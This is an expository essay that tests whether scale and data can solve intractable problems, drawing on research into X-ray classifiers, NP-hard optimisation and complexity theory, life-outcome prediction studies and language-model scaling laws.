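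Rules on approval and liability also slow adoption. American regulators ask much less of software that assists a doctor than of software that works alone, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed. European law requires human oversight of diagnostic AI. Hu (2026), a radiology resident, expects doctors to remain central for another 10 to 20 years, and disagrees with a claim by the head of New York's public hospitals that AI could replace a great many radiologists if regulators allowed it.

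Radiologists' other duties and the rules don't count against the general claim, which is about what networks can do. Even if a network read every scan perfectly, radiologists might still have plenty of work, and a legislature could still forbid hospitals to rely on it. But some rules do reflect the limits of networks. American regulators require software that works alone to refuse scans that are blurry or come from an unusual scanner, because networks often fail on such images.

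### Whether more data closes the gap

Distribution shift bears directly on the general claim. Mousa reports that performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Of the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one. A believer in scale would reply that developers should train on data from more hospitals.

In Zech and colleagues' study, training on two hospitals gave an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for training on one. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is only weak evidence that training on more hospitals helps. The gap between the test score and the Indiana score also widened, because the test score rose more. Balancing the disease rates almost eliminated the gap without adding any patients, but mainly by removing an advantage the network should never have had. The balanced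 network still scored only 0.732 in Indiana.

Better-prepared data also seem to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks to test collections of COVID-19 X-rays for particular shortcuts. It found that image sharpness and contrast indicated the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, and those networks still did badly elsewhere. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data does not necessarily cure shortcut learning, but that more accurately labelled and less biased data can reduce it.

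The number of images is therefore a poor measure of how much relevant data there is. Zech and colleagues' largest training set contained over 100,000 X-rays, but they came from only two hospitals, so they provided very little information about how X-rays vary between hospitals. AlphaGo's developers could make up for a similar shortage through self-play, but developers of X-ray classifiers have to persuade more hospitals to share their images.

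## Combinatorial optimisation, where intractable has a proof-based meaning

Combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best arrangement of a finite set of things, does not have the shortage of varied data that X-ray classifiers had. A program can generate as many travelling salesman problems as anyone wants and instantly calculate the length of any proposed route. Go has similar properties, which suggests that neural networks should suit these problems well. But "intractable" has a mathematical definition here, so some of the limits on networks follow from theorems, usually combined with an unproved but widely believed assumption.

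### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there are fixed numbers c and k such that it never needs more than

c × nᵏ

steps on an input of size n. Computer scientists use this as their working definition of "efficient". If k is 3, doubling the size of the input multiplies the bound by 8. An algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps is much worse, because adding a single city doubles the work.

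The number of round trips through n cities is (n − 1)!/2, since the starting point and the direction don't matter. A computer that checked a billion trips per second would need almost two years for the 6 × 10¹⁶ trips through 20 cities, and about 140 trillion years for 30 cities.

An algorithm from 1962 avoids checking every trip by building the best route out of the best routes through smaller sets of cities. It needs roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities that is about 420 million steps, which take a computer a second or so. For 60 cities it is about 4 × 10²¹, which would take more than 100,000 years at a billion steps per second.

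P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip through these cities shorter than 1,000 km?" is in NP because the trip itself is the proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, so solving it in polynomial time would prove that P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

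P ≠ NP would only imply that every efficient algorithm fails on *some* sets of cities. Joshi, Cappart and colleagues (2020) mention in *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* that Concorde, a conventional program that finds exact answers, has solved a problem with 109,399 cities, though it took seven and a half months.

### Go on boards of every size

These definitions concern how work grows with n, so they don't apply to a game with only one board size. Each of the 361 points on a standard Go board is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3³⁶¹ (about 10¹⁷²) arrangements of stones, and in principle a finite table could list the right answer for every situation. Theorists therefore study Go on n-by-n boards. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that, on these boards and with the Japanese version of the rule against repeating captures, deciding whether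 a player can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete.

EXPTIME contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in 2^p(n) steps, where p(n) is a polynomial. "Complete" means that generalised Go is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so generalised Go has none either, whether or not P = NP.

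AlphaGo's win on a single board size does not affect this theorem. AlphaGo also only had to play better than its opponent, whereas Robson's problem requires a correct answer for every position. KataGo's mistakes about rings of stones show that a superhuman program can fall far short of that standard.

### What advance training can change

Developers use an enormous amount of computation to train a network before giving it a problem to solve. An ordinary algorithm gets no such preparation, so it's reasonable to ask whether training avoids the limits above.

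For inputs of a given size, a trained network is a fixed calculation. If its parameters have a limited number of digits, it is equivalent to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The relevant class is P/poly, which contains a yes-or-no problem if, for every input size n, a circuit with at most polynomially many gates gives the right answer on every input of that size. The definition sets no limit on the work of finding the circuit, so training can take any amount of time. P/poly even contains some problems that no single computer program can solve for all sizes. A search program that runs a network many times stays within the same limits if the number of runs is polynomial in n.

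Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that

if NP ⊆ P/poly, then PH = Σ₂ᵖ

If small circuits could solve every problem in NP, the polynomial hierarchy (PH) would collapse to its second level, Σ₂ᵖ. The hierarchy sorts questions by how often they switch between "there is" and "for every". "Is there a route this short?" is on the first level, "Is there a plan that works for every possible breakdown?" is on the second, and questions with more switches are higher up.

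The main step of the proof swaps the order of "for every" and "there is". It starts with a question of the form "For every x, is there a y that passes a certain quick check?" If small circuits could solve NP, a small circuit could find a suitable y whenever one exists. The question would then have the same answer as "Is there a small circuit that, for every x, produces a y that passes the check?" A faulty circuit can't cause a false "yes", because its wrong answers would fail the check. Repeating the swap reduces any question with more alternations between "for every" and "there is" to two levels.

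Most complexity theorists think such a collapse is unlikely. If they are right, no amount of training can produce networks of polynomial size that solve every instance of the travelling salesman problem. Training can still produce a network that does well on the instances a firm usually faces, and the firm can spread the cost of training over thousands of later deliveries.

### Limits on approximate answers

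Many users would be happy with an answer close to the best. For some problems, even that is NP-hard to guarantee. In MAX-3SAT, the input is a list of conditions such as "x or not-y or z", each with three different variables. The task is to make each variable true or false so that as many conditions as possible hold. A condition fails for only one of the eight combinations of its three variables, so flipping a coin for each variable satisfies on average

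1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8

of the conditions. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when all the conditions can hold at once. Coin flips average 87.5%, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee 88% on every such list.

This bound applies to neural networks as much as to any other efficient method. If training takes longer than polynomial time, the bound requires assuming that NP is not contained in P/poly, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.

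The travelling salesman problem is easier to approximate when the cities are points on a flat map. Known polynomial-time algorithms can then find a trip whose length is within any chosen percentage of the shortest. If a network does badly on such maps, NP-hardness is a poor explanation, particularly when a conventional program does well.

### Unlimited examples that don't help

The theorems above allow for the possibility that hard instances are rare. In cryptography, nearly every instance has to be hard. A *pseudorandom function* F_k turns an input x into a bit, 0 or 1, using a secret key k. Anyone with the key can compute it easily. Let A be any efficient program that can request outputs for inputs of its choice and then guesses whether they came from F_k. The function is secure if

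|P(A guesses "F_k" when the outputs come from F_k) − P(A guesses "F_k" when they come from coin flips)|

shrinks faster than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, where n is the length of the key.

Suppose someone trains a network to predict F_k. A simulator can supply unlimited, correctly labelled examples, and the test cases can come from the same distribution as the training data. A small network with the key built into its parameters can compute the function perfectly. But no efficient training procedure can find that network, or even one that is right 51% of the time on new inputs. If one could, a codebreaker could train on some of the outputs and test the predictions on others. Doing better than chance would distinguish the outputs from random bits, which contradicts the security of the function.

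Each example rules out about half of the remaining keys, so somewhat more than 128 examples usually contain enough information to determine a 128-bit key. But finding it by trying all 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion keys per second. Nobody has proved that secure pseudorandom functions exist, but everyday encryption relies on functions that have resisted decades of attempts to break them.

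This is a strong counterexample to the general claim. If "enough computing power" includes enough to try every key, the claim becomes trivial, since trying every key doesn't require a neural network. The example is also a problem for the conditional claim if that claim requires only a clear score, a simulator, a verifier and practice that resembles the test. The list needs at least one more property, perhaps a pattern that training can pick up gradually. A partly trained Go program plays a little better than an untrained one, but a key that is almost right typically gives outputs no better than guesses.

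### Graph networks against a greedy algorithm

Most routing and scheduling problems contain patterns, so experiments are needed to find out whether networks handle them well. One popular test is the *maximum independent set* problem, which is also NP-hard. The input is a graph, meaning a set of nodes with links between some of them, and the task is to choose as many nodes as possible, no two of which are linked. If the nodes are exams and a link means that some student takes both, the answer is the largest set of exams that can be held at the same time.

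In 2022 Martin Schuetz and two colleagues presented a graph neural network for it. Such a network attaches numbers to each node and repeatedly updates them using those of its neighbours. The team reported that it matched or outperformed existing solvers and could handle millions of variables. In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) objected that the team had compared it with only one other algorithm for this problem, a slow one. They tried a much simpler method, which repeatedly picks the node with the fewest remaining neighbours and deletes those neighbours.

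On random graphs where every node has five neighbours, this greedy algorithm found independent sets 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million nodes, it was also more than 10,000 times faster, running on a laptop. Other standard methods came within about 1% of the estimated optimum, so Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi concluded that these graphs are probably easy. They proposed testing on graphs with more than 16 neighbours per node, where large independent sets are thought to be harder to find.

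Schuetz and Brubaker (2023) replied that this criticism rested on one unrepresentative problem, because greedy algorithms naturally do well on sparse graphs, which have few links per node. They pointed to their results on graph colouring, where neural networks showed the potential to beat greedy methods, especially on dense graphs.

Later experiments on dense graphs don't support that hope for independent sets. Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, trained four kinds of network on 4,000 graphs each and tested them mostly on new graphs of the same size and density. The table gives the average size of the sets found by the greedy algorithm, two of the networks (LwD and DIFUSCO) and KaMIS, the best conventional solver.

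| Nodes | Average neighbours per node | Greedy | LwD | DIFUSCO | KaMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 29.3 | 30.4 | 30.3 | 30.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 303.3 | 311.3 | 303.9 | 316.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 55.4 | 66.6 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 183.6 | 190.8 | 171.4 | 201.5 |

LwD, the oldest of the trained networks, was the best overall. It nearly matched KaMIS on the smallest graphs but fell 5% behind on the largest in the table, where its training ran out of time. DIFUSCO did worse than the greedy algorithm on both kinds of dense graph. Distribution shift can't explain these results, since the test graphs came from the same generator as the training graphs. Wu and colleagues reconstructed the order in which another network, LTFT, chose its nodes and found that it behaved much like the greedy algorithm.

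Each network had at most four days, usually on one GPU, and a believer in scale could object that this is tiny compared with the computing DeepMind used for Go. But KaMIS had a smaller budget, at most a day on a single thread of an ordinary processor, and it could handle graphs with a million nodes. The networks could not complete their training within their budget on graphs above 3,000 nodes.

### From small maps to large ones

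Training on small instances and using the network on large ones would avoid much of this computation. *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2019) was an early test of the idea.

The networks in *On Learning Paradigms* found nearly optimal routes through 20, 50 or 100 cities when they had trained on maps of that size, but none came close to the optimum on the largest maps, which had up to 500 cities. Their performance declined smoothly as the maps grew, so some of what they had learned carried over to larger maps.

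Joshi and colleagues trained networks on maps of 20 to 50 cities and tested them on maps of up to 200. They compared the networks with furthest insertion, a simple rule that starts with a small loop and keeps adding the city furthest from it. A network trained directly on 200-city maps didn't beat this rule even after 500 hours and 12.8 million examples. Of the networks they compared by training size, only the one trained on 100-city maps beat the rule on 200-city maps.

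Part of the trouble was that some networks add up the numbers from all of a city's neighbours. These totals grow when the map has more cities, so later layers receive values unlike any in training. Taking the average or the maximum worked better. Networks that learned by trial and error also kept improving when they were made bigger and given ten times as much data, including on maps larger than those in training. Those that learned from optimal routes stopped improving because they were trained repeatedly on the same 1.28 million solved examples.

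Combining networks with older methods also looks promising. Joshi and colleagues describe NeuroLKH, which works on maps of 5,000 cities. As in AlphaGo, a network guides the search, and the search algorithm, here a leading conventional one, does the exact calculation.

### Networks and language models on realistic problems

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCO*, compared 16 machine-learning solvers with the best conventional programs on eight kinds of problem, including delivery routes, factory schedules and the placing of warehouses. They took test cases from competitions and public collections, with maps of up to ten million cities, and gave each solver an hour per case. If a solver finds a route of length L and the best known length is L*, its gap is

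gap = (L − L*) / L

A route 11% longer than the best known one therefore has a gap of about 10%. A solver that finds no valid answer is given a gap of 100%.

LEHD, a neural route-finder, had a reported gap of 0.72% on a standard set of randomly generated maps. On the new tests, its average gap was 10% on the easy maps and 77% on the hard ones. The 77% partly reflects failures to finish, since LEHD builds a route one city at a time and could not complete the ten-million-city map within the hour, so the 10% is a better guide to the quality of its routes. Feng and colleagues attribute much of the drop in performance to distribution shift, because developers had usually trained and tested such networks on artificial maps of a single size.

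Networks improved weak conventional methods. On the easy maps, adding DIFUSCO to a simple method that keeps swapping pairs of links reduced its gap from 20.09% to 4.19%. But LKH-3, the best conventional program, had a gap of 0.03% without a network.

Feng and colleagues also tested three agents in which a language model writes a solving program, runs it and revises it. Their average gaps were 7% to 10% on the easy cases and 19% to 31% on the hard ones. But one agent, Self-Refine, beat KaMIS on the easier independent-set problems, and another, FunSearch, beat the best conventional solver on hard delivery problems with limited vehicle capacity. FunSearch did badly on the travelling salesman problem, which is also a routing problem. The agents mostly recombined known techniques, and Feng and colleagues suspect that the language models couldn't reliably identify which of their ideas were good.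 Language models have improved since 2025, so these averages probably understate what current agents can do.

### AlphaEvolve

In AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system, a language model proposes changes to a program, and a verifier runs the program and scores its output. The system bases further proposals on the best programs so far. It doesn't rely on the language model's judgement, so most proposals can be useless as long as the verifier identifies the good ones.

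One of AlphaEvolve's first successes was in multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4-by-4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4-by-4 matrices. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14 and equalled it for 38.

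For very large matrices, researchers want the smallest exponent ω such that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. People designed a new optimisation method that achieved about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve refined it to obtain the rest. For n = 1,000,000, the lower exponent alone would reduce the number of steps by about 0.2%. Matrix multiplication already has polynomial-time algorithms, so this result does not make any NP-hard problem easier.

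*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) used AlphaEvolve to prove that a version of the travelling salesman problem is harder to approximate than anyone had shown. In this version, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Hardness proofs translate another hard problem into this one, using small pieces of graph called gadgets to represent the original conditions, and a better gadget gives a stronger theorem. With a gadget that AlphaEvolve found, the paper proves that it is NP-hard to guarantee a trip within a factor of 111/110 of the shortest, improving on the previous record of 117/116. So unless P = NP, no efficient method, including any neural network, can guarantee a trip less than about 0.9% longer than the shortest on every instance.

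The verifier mattered a great deal. For a related problem about dividing graphs into groups, checking one gadget could take time exponential in its size. Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up the verifier, by about 10,000 times for the largest gadget, and then confirmed the final gadgets with a slow exhaustive check. They tried prompting a language model directly but could not get the same results.

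### Typical instances

NP-hardness does not prove that networks will fail in practice. A delivery firm doesn't need a guarantee about every possible map to plan good routes for tomorrow's parcels. LKH-3's gap of 0.03% shows that realistic instances of an NP-hard problem can be quite manageable, and nothing in the theory prevents a network from doing as well. The general claim is about practice, so NP-hardness does not refute it.

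However, if the reply is right, success depends on which instances are typical. Randomly generated maps were typical for LEHD, and its routes became much worse on maps from other sources. A firm whose customers move from the city to the suburbs could have the same problem.

Some problems are also hard on typical instances. Encryption is the clearest case, since a cipher would be useless if an attacker could read most messages. Random graphs may be another. According to Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, as the number of neighbours per node grows, the largest independent sets contain about twice as many nodes as any known efficient algorithm can find. Proving that an answer is the best possible can also be hard. Nagda and colleagues studied random graphs in which every node has four neighbours. Their efficient method can usually certify that, however the nodes are split into two groups, at most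 91.6% of the links run between the groups. If a conjecture by other researchers is correct, no efficient method can usually certify a figure below 91.1%, even though the true maximum appears to be lower.

Defenders of the general claim could exclude ciphers because people design them to resist attack. Problems from nature or business may contain more helpful patterns, just as evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably. That is plausible, but limiting the claim to problems with helpful patterns makes it a version of the conditional claim.

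## Predicting life outcomes, where the data may not contain the answer

A map of cities determines the shortest route through them, however long it takes to find. A Go position determines the best result each player can force, and a protein's sequence usually comes close to determining its shape. But when a social scientist tries to predict a fifteen-year-old's school grades from facts recorded by the age of nine, those facts may not determine the grades. Two children with identical records can get different grades, and a network given only those records will make the same prediction for both.

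### Irreducible error

Let X be the recorded facts about a person, Y the outcome and f(X) a model's prediction. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, use a standard result that splits the average squared error on new people into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

E(Y | X) is the average outcome among everyone with the same recorded facts, and Var(Y | X) is the average squared distance of their outcomes from that average. The first term on the right is the *irreducible error*. It depends on the outcome and on which facts were recorded, so more training examples and computing power don't change it. The second term, the *learning error*, is the distance between the model's predictions and the true group averages. More examples can reduce it, and it would be zero for a perfect model.

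Researchers usually report the result as R², which compares a model with the simplest possible guess:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the outcome of a person left out of the training data, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for that person, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting ȳ for everyone scores 0.

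As an invented example, suppose every pupil's grade average starts at 2.5. It goes up or down by 0.5 depending on something a survey recorded at age nine, with equal numbers of pupils in each group, and up or down by another 0.5 depending on a coin flip at fourteen. A quarter of pupils then get 3.5, half get 2.5 and a quarter get 1.5. Predicting 2.5 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.5. The best possible model predicts 3.0 for pupils with the favourable record and 2.0 for the rest. It is off by 0.5 every time, so its average squared error is 0.25 and

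R² = 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5

A model trained on too few pupils might predict 3.1 and 2.1 instead, which adds a learning error of 0.01 and lowers R² to 0.48. Data on ten million more pupils could raise R² by at most 0.02. But the remaining error is irreducible only for those inputs, because anyone who also knew how the coin landed could predict every grade exactly.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

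The best-known test of how predictable lives are used the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, visited their homes and gave the children psychological tests. In 2017, before releasing the data collected at age 15, the study's researchers and their colleagues held a contest, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and six outcomes at age 15 for half the families. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half: the child's grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver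 had lost a job or taken part in job training.

None of the 160 teams predicted accurately. The best R² was about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time. A regression with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

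The teams used many methods, including neural networks, but even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. The teams also tended to go wrong on the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes. Irreducible error would produce these results, but they don't prove that the error is irreducible. Every team learned from the same 2,121 families, so they could all have missed a pattern that only a larger sample would reveal.

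The six outcomes might also have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, therefore predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. Some outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (0.53) and whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63). But a regression on a single variable usually did nearly as well, and the full procedure improved R² by a median of only 0.01.

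Even for height, the apparent exception, a two-variable model matched the full procedure. The full procedure had an R² of 0.62 and the best single variable, the child's sex, had 0.33, but adding the child's height for their age at nine raised the simple model to 0.62. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods, so newer ones might do better, and they used only half the families, keeping the other half for a final check. Their study largely avoids the selection bias described at the start, because they included every outcome that met fixed criteria, whether or not it looked promising.

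### What the survey missed

To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the prediction of the contest's best model. Each lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

Some of the apparent causes arose only after age nine. A girl the researchers call Bella had a settled childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. She began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles attended an online school and spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

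Other causes were already present by age nine, but the survey didn't cover them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities for a time, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Sometimes the survey covered a cause, but too coarsely. Hennessey and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. On the survey, Hennessey described herself as "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, which didn't distinguish her from children whose relationships were merely distant.

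The researchers did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Each missing detail seemed to matter for only a few children. However, forty life stories can't show how much of the error each source causes, and people can find a turning point in almost any life in hindsight.

Recording more details would also make learning harder. Suppose an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed a model to consider each one alone and in combination with one other. The model would have to estimate

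1,000 + (1,000 × 999)/2 = 500,500

separate effects from 2,121 families. Extra variables can therefore reduce the irreducible error while increasing the learning error. Extra families reduce only the learning error, so a much larger study would help to show how much of the total it accounts for.

### life2vec and the Danish registers

Denmark keeps detailed records on all of its roughly six million residents. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used these records to train life2vec, a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. They translated each person's records from 2008 to 2015 into an artificial language, writing every diagnosis, job or salary payment as a short sentence marked with the date and the person's age. The network first learned general patterns by filling in hidden parts of these texts and recognising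 whether events were in the right order. The researchers then trained it to predict who would die in the four years from January 2016.

The life2vec researchers concluded that accurate predictions about individuals were possible, and contrasted this with the Fragile Families result. Among people aged 30 to 55, life2vec scored 0.41 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, 11% better than the alternatives they tried. Becker's Hospital Review's *New AI can predict a person's lifespan* gives the more widely quoted figure of 78% accuracy on 100,000 Danes aged 35 to 65.

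That figure is for a balanced sample, in which half the people died, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the general population, very few people of that age die within four years. Suppose the share is 1%, and the program is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. Among 100,000 people, it would correctly flag 780 of the 1,000 who die, but it would also flag 21,780 of the 99,000 who survive. Only about 3.5% of the people it flagged would die. That is 3.5 times the average risk, which might interest an insurer, but an individual would learn fairly little from it.

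Life2vec also does not show that the Fragile Families teams were held back by their sample size. The Danish data covered far more people, but they also included medical diagnoses, which are relevant to predicting death, and life2vec did better on people with more health events. A fairer comparison would use the same outcome and vary the number of people and the kind of information separately.

### More people or better questions

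A Dutch contest came close to doing that. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, report how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset came from government registers and had about four million people for training. The other came from a survey and had 987 people for training whose outcomes were known, but it also asked whether they intended to have children and when. The main score was

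F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of predicted parents who did have a child, and recall is the share of actual new parents whom the model identified.

| Best model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |
| Survey | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |

The scores aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Adjusting for this lowered the survey model's F1 to between 0.63 and 0.68. When Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller squared error, though it was trained on roughly 4,000 times fewer people.

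Training on more people raised the register model's F1 from 0.50, with a sample as small as the survey's, to 0.59 with the full population, but it gained little beyond about 100,000 people. The survey model depended heavily on the questions about intentions. A simple regression on people's stated intentions had an F1 of 0.64, and most of the contest's survey models did not beat it.

Newer kinds of network had no advantage here. One team adapted life2vec, and another trained a language model on life histories written in ordinary language, as *The Book of Life approach* (2025) proposes. Both scored 0.57. The winning models were boosted decision trees, an older method that builds a series of simple yes-or-no rules, each correcting the errors of those before it.

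Other recent results are more encouraging. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on the histories of about 65,000 people beat traditional models across 18 tasks. If so, the older models still had some learning error, which a better method could remove without data on more people. The new model's predictions could still be inaccurate. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) applied language models to essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Essays contain a lot of information that tick-box surveys miss, so the study improved the measurement as well as the models.

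### Missing information or chance

Sara McLanahan, who led the Fragile Families study, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck matters a great deal in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables. The Dutch survey supports the second explanation, since one well-chosen question helped prediction more than millions of extra records did. An optimist could add that phones and medical files contain much that surveys have never covered. Even an accident may be partly predictable from other records. If Bella's father had an undetected illness, for example, a medical scan might have revealed it.

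Matthew Salganik, who led the contest, is more doubtful. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, he said that going from four variables to about 13,000 had improved the predictions only slightly, so he didn't expect a "magical 13,001st variable" to make a huge difference. He was less sure about the effect of having data on a million times more families. He suggested that lives might resemble the weather or share prices, which nobody expects to predict perfectly.

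Researchers can estimate part of the role of chance in births. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on three facts about a person (age, partnership and intentions) and on luck in conceiving, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. Even a model given all three facts had an F1 score of only 0.86 to 0.94 for a group like the survey sample, depending on how many births resulted from contraceptive failure. The real survey model scored 0.76, so these kinds of luck explain only part of its error. The rest could come from missing information, poor methods or other chance events, such as a sudden job loss.

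People's reactions to predictions may also limit their accuracy, as the comparison with share prices suggests. If traders believe a share will rise tomorrow, they buy it today, and the forecast rise no longer happens. A school that expects a pupil to fail might arrange extra lessons, and the pupil might then pass. This could matter a great deal once institutions start using such predictions, but it can't explain the results above, because the outcomes had already happened when the researchers predicted them.

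Lundberg and colleagues suggest changing one part of a prediction task at a time, which would help settle the dispute. If adding people keeps improving the predictions, the problem is learning error. If adding people stops helping but new questions reduce the error, the data lacked information. To measure the effect of later events, researchers could predict the same grades from records that end at ages nine, twelve and fourteen. A large improvement as the gap shrinks would suggest that much of the error comes from events that hadn't yet happened at nine. Testing for reactions to the predictions would need an experiment, such as showing schools the predictions for a random half of their pupils and comparing the accuracy for the two halves.

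A defender of the general claim could fairly say that no method should have to predict a coin flip, and that solving a problem like this means predicting as accurately as the inputs allow. That definition makes the claim harder to test, because nobody knows what that level of accuracy is for most life outcomes. The conditional claim's list of properties must also include inputs that nearly determine the outcome, since exact answers are impossible without them.

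## Language models, where one method carried over to many tasks

Language models did no better than decision trees at predicting Dutch births, but they do well at a far wider range of tasks than any other kind of network. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 each needed their own network, training data and expert team. One language model can translate a letter, find a bug in a program and explain a tax form, even without separate training for each. This breadth is the best evidence for the claim that all intractable problems can be solved with scale and data.

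### Predicting the next word

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If x_t is the token that actually follows, the loss takes the same form as it did for chest X-rays:

loss = −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Training lowers the average loss over a huge collection of text. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains each right answer.

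Predicting text is very different from playing Go. No simulator can generate unlimited new text as informative as what people have written. There is also no rule that determines a winner, since a sentence may have several good continuations and the loss depends only on the one its writer chose. Predicting text also involves many different tasks, such as recalling a fact to continue "The capital of Mongolia is" and doing arithmetic to continue "347 + 285 =".

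In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, by putting a few solved addition problems in its input, followed by a new one. GPT-3 got all the two-digit problems right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, got only about half of the two-digit problems right.

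### What the scaling law predicts

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the average loss on new text closely followed

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

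Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data from a graph in that paper and found that the published constants fitted the data badly, because the program that fitted the curve had stopped too early. Their corrected constants, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, are noticeably different.

| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

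Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With the corrected constants,

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the parameters and ten times the text need a hundred times the computation. The predicted loss then falls to 1.886, which means the geometric average of the probability given to the right token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. Under the corrected law, no amount of scale could raise it above 16.2%. The original constants predict a loss of 1.814 for the larger model, slightly below the corrected law's minimum for any model.

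Each halving of the reducible part of the loss takes about 50 times as much computation and nearly seven times as much text, which is a problem when there is no simulator to generate more. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, a little over 200 times what Chinchilla used.

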